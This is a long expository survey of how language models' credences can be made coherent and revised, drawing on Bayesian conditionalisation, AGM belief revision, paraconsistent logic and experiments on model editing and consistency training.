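Credences are coherent if a single probability distribution over possible worlds can produce all of them. The distribution divides a total probability of 1 among the worlds, and the credence in a statement is the sum of the shares of the worlds where it is true. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025) give the example of a forecasting model that puts the chance of winning the 2024 US presidential election at 60% for both the Democrats and the Republicans. No distribution can produce both numbers, because the two parties can't win in the same world and so their chances can't add up to more than 100%.

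The traditional argument for coherence treats credences as prices. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) explains that someone with a credence of 0.6 in a statement should be willing to pay up to 0.60 for a ticket that is worth 1 if the statement is true. A Dutch book is a set of bets that are each fair at the reasoner's own prices but together lose money whatever happens. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that credences are coherent exactly when no Dutch book exists against them. The three emu credences, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8, fail this test. A bookmaker can sell the model tickets on all three statements for 2.40 and will pay out at most 2, since at most two of the statements are true.

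*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures incoherence by the largest guaranteed profit per unit staked. For the emu credences, this is 0.40 ÷ 3, or about 0.133. To make the credences coherent, at least one must change by at least this much, and none has to change by more. Lowering all three by that amount gives 0.767, 0.567 and 0.667, which are coherent.

Language models rarely bet, so an argument from accuracy may be more convincing than one from betting. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) extends a theorem showing that moving incoherent credences to the nearest coherent ones, measured by squared distance, lowers the total Brier loss in every possible world. For the emus, the nearest credences are again the three lowered by 0.133. Since emus are flightless birds, the total loss falls from 0.54 to 0.49. The credences in the two true statements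 get worse, but the credence in the false conditional improves by more. A yes-or-no repair can't guarantee an improvement unless we know which belief is false. However, the theorem covers only the worlds that the constraints allow, so its guarantee depends on the constraints being true.

### Conditionalisation

Coherence concerns credences at one time. Conditionalisation is the Bayesian rule for changing them. When a reasoner learns e and nothing else, the new credence in any statement h is the old credence in h given e:

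P_new(h) = P_old(h | e) = P_old(h and e) ÷ P_old(e)

The reasoner removes every world where e is false and scales up the probabilities of the remaining worlds until they add up to 1, which preserves the ratios between them.

A Bayesian who reads a document stating that emus can fly updates on the fact that the document states this, and so can still doubt the claim. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.2 that emus can fly, and such a document is three times as likely to exist if they can as if they cannot. Reading it raises the credence to (0.2 × 3) ÷ (0.2 × 3 + 0.8), or about 0.43. AGM revision would have accepted the claim outright. A model that followed conditionalisation would also reach the same final credences whatever the order of its training documents.

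A second betting argument, due to the philosophers David Lewis and Paul Teller, supports conditionalisation. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) applies it by comparing a model's present prediction with the average of the predictions it would make after seeing each possible piece of evidence, weighted by the probability the model assigns to that evidence. The two are equal for a reasoner who conditionalises. If they differ by d on a yes-or-no question, a bookmaker who trades both before and after the evidence arrives can be sure of winning d ÷ (1 + d) of the model's initial wealth. If the present prediction is 0.6 and the weighted average is 0.5, the model would lose about 9%.

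### Posterior regularisation

Conditionalisation describes an ideal reasoner, and a developer needs a training objective. Ganchev, Graça and colleagues (2010), in *Posterior Regularization for Structured Latent Variable Models*, provide one that comes close. They wanted to train programs that label the parts of speech in a sentence, using knowledge such as that a sentence normally contains a verb. Let p_θ be the distribution over answers given by a model with weights θ, L(θ) its ordinary training objective, and Q the set of distributions that satisfy the constraints. Training maximises

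L(θ) − min KL(q‖p_θ), with the minimum taken over every q in Q

KL(q‖p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum of q(w) log(q(w) ÷ p(w)) over all worlds w. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The algorithm alternates between finding the q in Q nearest to the current model and training the model towards that q.

Pres and colleagues adopt this as the third of their general objectives for consistency training, but their printed formula has a plus sign before the KL term. Since training maximises the whole expression, the plus sign would reward a model for moving away from consistency. They describe the model as moving towards the nearest consistent distribution, which requires the minus sign that Ganchev and colleagues use.

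The constraints of Ganchev and colleagues need to hold only on average. Those of Pres and colleagues are strict, because their consistency function is never positive and its average must reach 0. All of q's probability must then fall on S, the set of worlds that satisfy the constraints. In that case the nearest distribution is the original one conditioned on S:

1. For any world w in S, p(w) = p(S) × p(w | S).
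2. Substituting this into the definition gives KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖p(· | S)) − log p(S).
3. The last term does not depend on q, and KL(q‖p(· | S)) reaches its minimum of zero only when q = p(· | S).

Posterior regularisation with strict constraints therefore moves a model towards what a Bayesian would believe after learning that the constraints are true. This result depends on the direction of the divergence. Pres and colleagues also mention a version with KL(p‖q), which is infinite for every allowed q if the model gives any probability to a forbidden world.

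### A coherent result from a false rule

Suppose a model has credences of 0.9 in "emus are birds" and 0.2 in "emus can fly", treats the two as independent, and must satisfy the rule that emus can fly if they are birds. The third column of the table shows the result of conditioning on the rule. The last column shows the result of moving to the nearest distribution in which the rule has a probability of only 0.7. Philosophers call this method Jeffrey conditionalisation, after Richard Jeffrey.

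| | Original | Rule certain | Rule at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emus are birds and can fly | 0.18 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| Emus are birds and cannot fly | 0.72 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Emus are not birds and can fly | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Emus are not birds and cannot fly | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Credence in "emus are birds" | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Credence in "emus can fly" | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Total Brier loss on these two statements | 0.05 | 0.64 | 0.31 |

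Treating the rule as certain produces new credences that are perfectly coherent but much less accurate, because the rule is false and conditioning on it gives the actual world zero probability. Giving the rule a probability of 0.7 reduces accuracy less and leaves the actual world some probability, which later evidence can raise.

Training can make the result even worse. If the model answers each question separately, it can learn the credences 0.64 and 0.71 but not the connection between them. Treated as independent, those credences still imply a probability of 0.18 that emus are birds that cannot fly, which the next round of training then tries to remove. If the ordinary training objective doesn't counteract this, repeated rounds push "emus can fly" towards 1 and "emus are birds" towards 0.5.

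### Comparing edited models with an ideal Bayesian

Hase and colleagues tested model editing using artificial text about people, places and properties from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They trained a small model with 83 million parameters on the text's 204 million tokens (words or word fragments) until it had memorised over 90% of the 100,000 facts.

Their ideal Bayesian learned from the same text by counting. For each person and property, it started with one imaginary observation of every possible answer, then added the observations in the text. Its credence in an answer was that answer's share of the total. When a property depended on another, as occupation did on place of education, it averaged over the possible causes. For example, it calculated its credence that someone was an architect by weighting the share of architects from each school by the probability that the person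 had studied there. An edit counted as 1,000 new observations, or as just enough to bring the credence to 0.95.

The researchers then made the same edits to the language model by fine-tuning a small number of added weights. These are the results for edits that should also have changed the answer about a dependent property:

| | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the Bayesian on the edited fact | 90% | 100% |
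| Agreement with the Bayesian on the dependent fact | 97% | 1% |
| Average error in the probability of the dependent fact | 0.34 | 0.59 |

In one case, Hase and colleagues changed the claim about where Grace Stone Coates had studied. The Bayesian's best guess about her occupation moved from Hollywood producer to politician, but the language model's did not. The language model also did not come to accept the new sentence about her education when the words "is true" followed it. Hase and colleagues note that a larger model might do better.

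Five of their twelve open problems with model editing concern what a reasoner should believe after an edit, and Bayesian theory does not remove them:

- **Background beliefs.** The same evidence can rationally lead two reasoners to different conclusions. A strange answer after an edit may come from a bad update or from unusual beliefs the model already held.
- **Many possible worlds.** If Obama and Trudeau were compatriots, they could both be American, both Canadian or both something else, and nobody knows what probabilities a model should give these options.
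- **Complete corrigibility.** Developers may want a model to accept any edit, but some edits have consequences that no one can work out. If the moon were made of cheese, it is unclear what the Apollo missions brought back.
- **Missing context.** An edit such as "The Space Needle is in London" comes without a source, so a model cannot judge how strong the evidence is.
- **Coherence at all cost.** Working out every consequence takes computation that a model could spend on its other tasks.

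Another of the twelve problems may explain the experimental result. Fine-tuning raises the probability of a particular string of words, and Hase and colleagues see no reason why a few steps of it should make a model revise its beliefs rationally. Ordinary training uses a fixed body of text and never requires a model to revise anything.

Later editing methods have not solved the problem. *SUIT*, a 2025 paper, tested three methods on 100 edits to facts about well-known subjects. Accuracy on questions about the logical consequences of each edit was between 19% and 26%.

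Models update much better on evidence in a prompt, which doesn't change their weights. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models came closer to Bayesian updating. Filbry and colleagues asked models to identify fictional proteins from simulated experiments, with all the relevant probabilities in the prompt. Models that answered immediately gave credences far from the correct ones, while recent models that reasoned first were almost exactly right in the simpler version of the task. In the harder version, which has no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro came close by writing and running a simulation.

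Training can also teach this skill. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) studied models that recommend flights after observing a user's earlier choices. A model fine-tuned on an ideal Bayesian's recommendations, which were sometimes wrong, agreed with that Bayesian on 84% of new cases. A model fine-tuned on the users' true choices agreed with it on only 69%. Neither result shows how to write a new fact into a model's weights along with its consequences.

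### Certainty and the lottery

If believing a statement means having a credence of 1 in it, conditionalisation and AGM agree whenever new evidence is compatible with the old beliefs. Both add the evidence and everything that follows from it together with those beliefs. When the evidence contradicts a belief, the evidence had a prior probability of zero and the formula for conditionalisation divides by zero, so a Bayesian can never give up a certainty by conditioning. AGM was designed for this case, and it lets a reasoner give up any belief except a logical truth.

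The obvious remedy, counting a statement as believed when its credence passes some threshold below 1, can produce contradictory beliefs, as the philosopher Henry Kyburg showed in 1961. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, the credence that any given ticket will lose is 0.999. With a threshold of 0.99, a reasoner believes of every ticket that it will lose, and also believes that one of them will win. Together these beliefs are contradictory, although the credences are coherent. The preface paradox raises the same difficulty for an author who believes each claim in their book but expects to have made a mistake somewhere. AGM's belief sets contain everything that follows from their members, so they cannot be sets of highly probable statements.

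A training method that requires consistent true-or-false labels works badly for a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner. Every consistent labelling marks one particular ticket as the winner, and all 1,000 labellings are equally probable. A method that picks the most probable labelling would therefore have to choose one arbitrarily, and would teach the model a claim that has one chance in a thousand of being true.

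Inferences from few premises are much safer. Dragonevskiy builds on the logician Ernest Adams's theorem that the doubt about a deduced conclusion (1 minus its credence) is at most the sum of the doubts about its premises. A conclusion deduced from ten premises with credences of 0.99 therefore has a credence of at least 0.90. For the 1,000 lottery tickets, the doubts add up to 1, so the theorem allows the conclusion to have a credence of 0.

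### Bridges between credences and beliefs

Hannes Leitgeb's stability theory (2014) keeps both AGM and probability by restricting what a reasoner may believe. With a finite number of worlds, the reasoner may believe that the actual world is in some set only if each world in the set is more probable than all the worlds outside it combined. In the original emu distribution, "emus are birds and cannot fly" qualifies, since 0.72 is more than 0.28. In the lottery, the reasoner can believe only that some ticket will win. But if the reasoner distinguishes only two possibilities, that ticket 1 wins and that another ticket wins, the belief that ticket 1 will lose qualifies too. As with merging, the result depends on how someone divides the possibilities.

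Hanti Lin and Kevin Kelly (2012) instead give up part of AGM. Their reasoner rules out any world much less probable than the most probable one. Suppose a model sees a blurred photograph of a bird and assigns probability 0.52 to an emu, 0.32 to an ostrich and 0.16 to a rhea. If it rules out any bird less than a third as probable as the most probable one, it believes the bird is an emu or an ostrich. If it then learns that the bird is not an emu, AGM requires it to conclude "ostrich". But the rhea is now half as probable as the ostrich, so Lin and Kelly's reasoner concludes only "ostrich or rhea". They proved that no sensible rule for turning credences into beliefs makes AGM revision always agree with conditionalisation.

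Wolfgang Spohn's ranking theory (1988) replaces probabilities with whole numbers that represent how strongly a reasoner disbelieves each possible world. Conditioning subtracts ranks instead of dividing probabilities, so evidence against a firm belief never leads to division by zero. The ranks behave roughly like orders of magnitude of probability. This makes ranking theory a natural way to carry out repeated AGM revisions, but it cannot express that each lottery ticket will probably lose while one must win.

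### Does a model have a distribution to update?

Conditioning starts from a distribution over possible worlds, and a language model has no explicit list of worlds with probabilities. However, Andrews and Sarkar explain that coherence requires a distribution only over the possibilities that the statements in question distinguish. Two statements about emus, for example, distinguish four possibilities. Large groups of statements are still a problem because checking them for full coherence is NP-complete. Dragonevskiy proposes checking small groups, which is feasible but misses contradictions that involve more statements.

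A harder problem is that separate credences do not determine a joint distribution. The emu calculation assumed independence, but credences of 0.9 and 0.2 also fit other distributions. Conditioning those on the same rule can give "emus are birds" a credence anywhere from 0.5 to 0.67 and "emus can fly" one anywhere from 0.67 to 1. A developer would also have to ask about combinations, such as whether emus are birds that can fly.

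The answers may also come from different distributions. Filbry and colleagues asked three models for probabilities of related future events. When they asked each question in a separate chat, the answers were incoherent in more than half of the 30 scenarios for almost every combination of model and type of test. When they asked all the questions in one chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers were incoherent in 10% of cases, and those of Gemma 4 31B, a smaller open model, in one of 30.

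Dragonevskiy proves that ordinary training can produce this pattern even in a model that predicts text perfectly. If half the training text comes from an author who says emus can fly and half from one who denies it, and each has a recognisable style, a question in the first author's style might get a credence of 0.7 and the same question in the other style 0.3. Both numbers correctly predict the text, but a user's style is no evidence about emus. More data would not remove the difference, because the training objective never compares answers across contexts. Dragonevskiy added such a comparison by training small models against an adversary that looks for Dutch books. Incoherence between statements and their negations fell about a hundredfold, but in half the runs the credences became uninformative. Adding a term that rewarded the model for matching known answers fixed this.

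## Leaving some contradictions in place

The previous four approaches all aim at a consistent result. The fifth holds that a reasoner is sometimes better off keeping a contradiction, at least for a while. Its supporters can accept that contradictory beliefs are never all true, but they claim that the available repairs sometimes do more harm than the contradiction.

### Does a language model have to be consistent?

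Hofweber and colleagues distinguish irrational from arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, because a standard of rationality applies and the person falls short of it. A toaster is arational, because no such standard applies to it. They argue that a model fresh from pretraining is arational too:

1. Whether an internal state is defective depends on what the state is for.
2. The internal states of a pretrained model are for predicting the text in its training data.
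3. That text contradicts itself.
4. A model that captures the text well should therefore have contradictory states, and a demand for consistency would work against its purpose.

People are in a different position because they learn from the world, which contains no contradictions even when the evidence about it conflicts. The demand for consistency also applies to a model trained for truthfulness, because its states are then judged by whether they are true, and contradictory beliefs cannot all be true. Training on text that developers chose because it was true might have the same effect, but training on text that merely happened to be true would not.

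An obvious objection to the second premise is that a model may build an accurate picture of the world because this helps it predict text. Hofweber and colleagues reply that accuracy is then only a means to prediction, so a model would not be defective if it had a simpler, false picture that predicted the text better.

The step from the third premise to the conclusion is weaker. A historian can write a consistent account of two chroniclers who contradict each other. Similarly, a model could predict both astronomy textbooks and flat-earth forums from a consistent record of who writes what. Contradictory text does lead to contradictory credences when researchers infer them from a model's answers, since the answers can vary with the style of the question, as Dragonevskiy proved. But it doesn't follow that the model's picture of the world is contradictory.

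Hofweber and colleagues also acknowledge a gap in the claim about tuned models. Raters reward answers that match their beliefs, which may be false. They also disagree, so their feedback can push a model towards contradictory answers, just as the original text did. And because a tuned model is still meant to capture its pretraining text, a contradiction in its answers could be a failure of rationality or an accurate reflection of that text.

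To separate the two, Hofweber and colleagues recommend training models from scratch on text with a known amount of contradiction. They report that in Hase and colleagues' experiment, the model's probabilities tracked how incoherent the text was, which they take as largely favourable to the idea that norms of rationality affect models. But a model that only copied the statistics of its text would show the same pattern.

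Even if the argument succeeds, it does not excuse contradictions in a chatbot tuned for truthfulness. It is more relevant to when developers should train for consistency. A consistency objective during pretraining would compete with the task of predicting contradictory text, so developers have a reason to add it afterwards. They can also want consistency for their users' sake without any norm requiring it of the model, just as editors correct dictionary entries that contradict each other even though a dictionary has no duty to be rational.

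### The preface paradox

Another argument is that even a reasoner who aims at the truth can rationally have contradictory beliefs. *The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) describes an author who believes every statement in a new book. Readers found mistakes in the author's earlier books, so the author also believes that this one contains a mistake. Each of these beliefs seems sensible, but they cannot all be true.

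Suppose the author has a credence of 0.99 in each of 100 independent claims. The chance that all of them are true is only about 0.37, so the author should think the book probably contains an error, with a credence of about 0.63. In a book of 230 such claims, the chance of an error is just over 0.9.

Makinson's tentative solution was that a set of beliefs can be irrational even when each belief in it is rational, and that the example shows only that each belief is rational. He acknowledged the perhaps unwelcome implication that the author must change some beliefs to have a rational set.

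It is hard to say which ones. Giving up the belief in the preface means ignoring experience. Giving up a single claim in the book barely helps, because the remaining 99 are still probably not all true. The table shows how many claims the author would have to give up to be confident that the rest contain no error:

| Claims kept | Chance that all of them are true | True claims given up, on average |
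|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 49.5 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 89.1 |

To be 90% confident that the book has no errors, the author must discard about 89 true claims to remove roughly one false one. A training method that repaired beliefs this way would leave a model with very little knowledge.

Makinson later helped create AGM, which cannot represent this author's beliefs because its only inconsistent belief set is the one that contains every sentence. In *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* (2012), he argued that one lesson of the two paradoxes is that inconsistent beliefs can be rational, and he proposed criteria for when it is reasonable to keep them.

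Some philosophers deny that the author is inconsistent. Jacquette, in *Logic of the Preface Paradox*, removes the contradiction by indexing the author's two claims differently. A Bayesian can say that a credence of 0.99 in each claim in the book is coherent with a credence of 0.63 that the book contains an error. On this account, the contradiction appears only when someone converts the credences into plain beliefs, as in the lottery paradox.

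The Bayesian reply also limits which contradictions the paradox can justify. If several statements cannot all be true, at least one is false in every possible world, so coherent doubts about them (1 minus each credence) must add up to at least 1. The author's doubts meet this condition, because those about the 100 claims alone add up to 1. The model with three beliefs about emus is incoherent, because its doubts of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 add up to only 0.6. A coherent reasoner can give every statement in a contradictory set a credence of 0.99 only if the set has at least 100 members. The preface paradox therefore does not justify a model's confidence in both a statement and its negation.

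### What an early repair can destroy

The reason for leaving smaller contradictions in place is different. Suppose a training method resolves the emu case by dropping the true belief that emus cannot fly. The model then consistently believes that emus are flying birds, so a later search for contradictions won't find the error. If the contradiction had remained, it would have led a reviewer to check the three statements, at least one of which was false.

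The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) gives the example of Niels Bohr's theory of the atom, in which electrons orbit the nucleus without radiating energy. The theory also included Maxwell's equations, which imply that an orbiting electron radiates. Physicists worked with both parts and did not draw arbitrary conclusions from the contradiction. A rule requiring immediate consistency would have made them discard one part before they had anything better.

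Belief revision theory can describe this kind of delay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief revision describes external revision, in which a reasoner adds a new sentence to a belief base before removing its negation, the reverse of the usual order. In between, the reasoner holds both. The formal theory does not represent time explicitly, so it does not specify how long the contradictory stage should last. A reasoner could use that stage to look for more evidence.

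### Consistency through vagueness

A model under pressure to be consistent can also stop saying anything definite. If it answers "that depends on the definition" to every question about emus, none of its answers conflict. Pres and colleagues therefore warn against rewarding consistency alone. They propose either combining consistency training with objectives that reward helpfulness and specificity, or adding it as a later refinement with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

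An invented example shows why the balance matters. Suppose that a model gives definite answers, that 80% of them are right, and that it contradicts itself in 10% of the cases tested. A developer awards 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for a vague one, and subtracts λ points for each contradiction:

- Definite answers: 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.1λ = 0.6 − 0.1λ
- Vague answers: 0

Without a reward for right answers, training favours vague answers at any positive λ. Adding the reward makes training favour definite answers only when λ is below 6, so a reward for specific answers helps only if the penalty for contradiction is not too large.

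Pres and colleagues present this as a risk, not a measured result. Dragonevskiy found a numerical version of it in small models, where training against incoherence made their credences uninformative in half the runs. A model should be undecided when its evidence is balanced, but a model that becomes vague to avoid a penalty loses information it had.

### How paraconsistent logic contains a contradiction

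Anyone who keeps a contradiction has to stop it from spreading. In classical logic it spreads to everything, as a short proof shows:

1. Emus can fly.
2. Therefore emus can fly or Paris is in Italy. (An "or" statement needs only one true half.)
3. Emus cannot fly.
4. Therefore Paris is in Italy. (One half of the "or" statement is false, so the other must be true.)

Logicians call this explosion, and a logic that blocks it is paraconsistent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, William of Soissons discovered the argument in the twelfth century, and the Cologne School of the late fifteenth century resisted it by rejecting the rule used in line 4. A paraconsistent logic limits what a reasoner may infer from contradictions, and a reasoner can adopt one without believing that any contradictions are true.

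One way to block explosion is to add a third truth value. *Source-Sensitive Belief Change* (2017) uses a logic with the values 1 for true, −1 for false and 0 for both true and false. A reasoner may accept a sentence with the value 1 or 0, and an inference is valid only if it never leads from acceptable premises to an unacceptable conclusion. The negation of a sentence with the value 0 also has the value 0, and an "or" statement takes the higher value of its halves. So if "emus can fly" has the value 0 and "Paris is in Italy" has the value −1, lines 1 to 3 of the proof all have the value 0, and the reasoner may accept them and keep the contradiction about emus. Line 4 has the value −1, so the step to it is invalid.

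The cost is that the rule in line 4 is no longer valid anywhere, even for sentences with no contradiction in sight. A reasoner who knows that a key is in the drawer or the car, and that it is not in the drawer, could not conclude that it is in the car. Coniglio, Figallo and Testa (2024), in *Paraconsistent Belief Revision*, work with logics that avoid this cost by adding an operator, ∘, that marks a sentence as consistent. Their logics include the axiom

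∘p → (p → (¬p → q))

A contradiction about p implies everything only if the reasoner has also marked p as consistent. Ordinary reasoning therefore works for marked sentences, and the reasoner can hold contradictions about unmarked ones without being committed to every other sentence.

The operator also affects which beliefs a reasoner can give up. In one such theory, a reasoner strongly accepts p by accepting both p and ∘p, and cannot then give up p without first giving up ∘p. This protects core beliefs, much as Makinson's screened revision does, but the protection is itself a belief that the reasoner can withdraw. Most earlier logics of this family did not let a reasoner freely replace a sentence with a logically equivalent one, which made it impossible to define an entrenchment ordering. Coniglio and colleagues construct a logic, RCbr, that allows such replacement. Eliano (2026), in *AGM-like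 Paraconsistent Partial Meet Abductive Expansion Operation*, has since used RCbr for a form of belief change in which a reasoner adds explanations.

Language models don't follow the rules of classical logic, so a model that accepts a contradiction about albatrosses doesn't begin to accept every other statement. Explosion is more of a problem for the programs that developers attach to models. If a solver must satisfy hard rules that contradict each other, it finds no permitted set of answers. According to the encyclopedia, contradictions are common in databases and no general procedure finds them all. A system that removes every contradiction it detects therefore still needs protection against the ones it misses.

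### The case for repairing them anyway

A contained contradiction is still harmful, because at least one of the contradictory beliefs must be false, and a developer who leaves them alone knowingly leaves an error in the model. The preface paradox weakens this objection for large sets of beliefs, where removing one error can mean giving up dozens of true beliefs. The objection is much stronger for a few confident beliefs. A developer who does not know which of them to drop can still improve the model slightly by moving its credences to the nearest coherent ones, as the accuracy theorem in the previous section shows.

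Contradictions also make a model easy to manipulate. Pres and colleagues point out that current models are highly sensitive to wording and tend to shift their answers towards opinions the user expresses. A model that holds both "emus can fly" and "emus cannot fly" may give each user whichever answer the question suggests, and nobody could detect the problem from a single conversation. Makinson's author can't be manipulated this way because he defends the same claims to every reader. The case for leaving a contradiction in place is weaker when it makes the model's answers change with the wording.

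Finally, a model with contradictory beliefs still has to respond to users. If it believes both that a drug is safe with alcohol and that it is not, it can report the conflict, give the answer with the higher credence, or recommend the safer course. Each option needs a rule, so postponing the repair of a belief still leaves a choice about how to act on it. The author in the preface paradox can follow a fairly clear rule and rely on single claims at 0.99 but not on all 100 together at 0.37. Makinson's 2012 paper makes a related proposal, which is to keep the step from separate beliefs to their conjunction but treat it as a "lossy" rule. No rule of this kind settles how a model should answer the question about the drug.

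### Recording and postponing in training

A training method could treat contradictions as open cases instead of resolving each one as it appears:

1. **Record.** The developer questions the model on connected statements and stores each clash, with the credences, the wording of the questions and any source documents.
2. **Sort.** If the doubts add up to at least 1, the clash may come only from many small uncertainties, and the model can keep its credences. If they add up to less, the credences are incoherent and the case needs attention. Cases where a wrong answer could do harm go first.
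3. **Hold back.** The developer leaves the disputed statements, and conclusions that depend on them, out of the material that teaches the model what is true.
4. **Answer.** In the meantime, the model learns to say that its information conflicts and to give both sides.
5. **Reopen.** New evidence, a trusted source or a human reviewer settles the case, and the developer then trains on the result. A deadline prevents the list from growing indefinitely.

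A model's belief in a statement can change even when the developer holds that statement back, because all of the model's beliefs share the same weights. Training on other birds, for example, can change what it believes about emus. The developer would therefore have to question the model again before closing a case. The fourth step could also teach the model to be vague about everything, unless training rewards definite answers to undisputed questions.

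Results from two methods described earlier give this policy some indirect support. REFLEX repaired contradictions immediately, but its accuracy hardly changed. In one experiment, Deductive Closure Training was more accurate when the model discarded doubtful links between beliefs before the repair. This resembles postponement because the method no longer forces a choice between beliefs whose link is uncertain. But postponement would keep the doubtful links for later review instead of discarding them permanently.

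A direct test could use artificial text like the text Hase and colleagues created. Researchers would plant contradictions in it and withhold the evidence that settles them until later in training. One copy of a model would repair each contradiction immediately, and another would record it and wait. Comparing how accurate the two copies are, and how often they give a definite answer, would show whether waiting preserves true beliefs or only delays the same mistakes.

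## Whether trained models follow any revision rule

A revision principle can guide training only if training can change a model's beliefs in the way the principle requires. AGM revision turns a belief set and a new sentence into a new belief set, but training uses text to change a model's weights, and researchers then have to find out what the model believes. Nothing guarantees that the beliefs before and after training fit the AGM postulates.

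### A proof for small networks

In *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl*, Aravanis (2025) argues that training a neural network amounts to a series of belief changes. The argument covers networks in which signals pass only from inputs to outputs and every input and output is 0 or 1. Each combination of inputs counts as a possible world. The network's belief set contains whatever is true in every world for which the network outputs 1.

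Suppose a network has one input for whether emus are birds and another for whether they can fly. If it outputs 1 for every combination except "emus are birds and cannot fly", it believes that if emus are birds, they can fly. Each weight update can change some outputs, so training produces a sequence of belief sets.

In earlier work, Aravanis proved that any single step in this sequence is equivalent to one revision followed by one contraction:

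K₂ = (K₁ * p) ÷ q

K₁ and K₂ are the belief sets before and after the step, and p and q are sentences. This proof used amnesic revision, which keeps only the new sentence and its consequences when that sentence conflicts with existing beliefs. The 2025 paper instead uses operations that satisfy the Darwiche–Pearl postulates. It proves that one fixed pair of these operations can describe a whole training run if the run also meets a condition that amounts to each output changing at most once.

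The condition held in two small experiments. In the first, a network learned to output 1 when at least two of its three inputs were 1. It began by giving 1 for all eight input combinations, then corrected its four errors in three steps and never changed a corrected answer back. In the second, a network learned to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones in 30 images. Aravanis expects the condition to hold often in practice but does not claim it always does.

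The proof has a serious limitation for developers, because it chooses p and q after the step, using the result. Suitable sentences exist for any two belief sets, so the formula for single steps would also fit a network with randomly scrambled weights. If a network trained on "emus cannot fly" also stops believing that emus live in Australia, the formula can treat this as revision by a longer sentence, which denies both that emus can fly and that they live in Australia. A developer needs to know whether the result matches revision by the sentence in the training data, and Aravanis leaves the exact relation between p, q and that data to future work.

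Language models can violate the condition that outputs change at most once. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on unrelated data removed some earlier edits, particularly when it adjusted all the weights instead of a small added set. In those cases, the model had accepted the edited claim and then stopped accepting it. This also conflicts with the Vacuity postulate, because the unrelated data did not contradict the edit.

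### Revision within a prompt

Revision is easier to test when the new information comes in a prompt, because the prompt can also list the beliefs the model should start with.

*AGM-Bench*, a 2026 benchmark, tests seven models on 2,400 artificial reasoning problems in which new information may contradict earlier information. All seven usually accepted the new information (Success) and avoided contradictions (Consistency). These are modest achievements, since a reasoner that forgot all its earlier beliefs would also pass both tests.

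The models often violated AGM's Inclusion postulate, which limits the revised beliefs to the old beliefs, the new sentence and their joint consequences. They also lost unrelated beliefs. Some of these losses might be compatible with AGM, because its basic postulates don't require unrelated beliefs to be kept when the new sentence contradicts the old ones.

When revisions were repeated, models also kept information that later messages had retracted and dropped beliefs that the new evidence did not affect. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 handled single revisions better than ordinary chat models but got worse faster over several. Both date from early 2025, and newer models may do better.

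Withdrawing information is a separate test, because a conclusion can remain justified after losing one of its reasons. Park, Lim and Choi (2026) tested ten open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* In their simplest task, a model must choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody has priority, the one with the highest score. In one example, B has both priority and the highest score, so B is still the right choice after the researchers withdraw the statement about priority. In matching cases, another candidate has the highest score, so the answer should change.

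The table shows the average accuracy of the ten models when they answered without writing out any reasoning:

| Task | Before withdrawal | After, if the answer should stay | After, if the answer should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 100.0% | 46.7% | 93.1% |
| Tracking changes in a situation (bAbI) | 76.1% | 64.5% | 56.4% |
| Logic problems (FOLIO) | 63.1% | 30.9% | 81.3% |
| Logic problems (ProofWriter) | 52.7% | 28.6% | 42.3% |

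On three of the four tasks, the models did worse when the answer should stay the same. They often dropped a conclusion along with one of its supports. Some responses appeared to rule out a candidate who had lost priority, as if the withdrawal were evidence against choosing the candidate. In AGM terms, this treats contraction, which removes a belief, as revision by a sentence that contradicts it. The models also differed widely, with Llama-3.1-8B right 91% of the time and Qwen3-14B 17% in candidate cases where the answer should stay the same.

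Writing a short explanation before answering raised accuracy in these candidate cases from 46.7% to 74.5%. Instructions to review the remaining evidence added an average of only 3.2 percentage points across the four tasks in cases where the answer should stay the same. Fine-tuning on examples of the same task added 31.5 to 53.2 points, but fine-tuning on the candidate task added only 2 to 6 points on the other three. Park and colleagues therefore leave open whether the models learned to reassess evidence or only the patterns of a particular task.

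*Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's beliefs stayed consistent as the prompt grew longer. It used multiple-choice questions in which every option is correct, so that problem-solving ability would not affect the result. Increasing model size alone did not improve consistency. Further training on code and mathematics did, although the models trained this way also made more logical errors.

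### What training does to other beliefs

Hase and colleagues found that edits barely carried over to dependent beliefs. *PropMEND* (Liu, Durrett and Choi, 2025) tested Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, and measured both how far edits carried over and how much they damaged beliefs that should stay the same.

One of their examples of a new fact is that Keir Starmer was elected prime minister of the UK. A question about the prime minister's year of birth then requires the model to combine the new fact with older knowledge. Other questions have answers that appear word for word in the new sentence, or ask about facts that should not change. Another language model graded the answers, with these scores out of 100:

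| Method | Answer appears in the new sentence | Answer must be inferred | Answer should not change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new information | 11.6 | 9.2 | 27.7 |
| Ordinary training on the sentence | 76.0 | 7.8 | 16.0 |
| New sentence in the prompt | 36.7 | 22.4 | 28.7 |
| PropMEND | 75.7 | 22.4 | 35.4 |

(The last column covers only questions whose answers do not appear in the new sentence.)

Ordinary training taught the model to repeat the sentence, but it did not improve the model's inferences and damaged knowledge that should have stayed the same. All the inference scores are low, partly because the small model lacked much of the background knowledge the inferences required.

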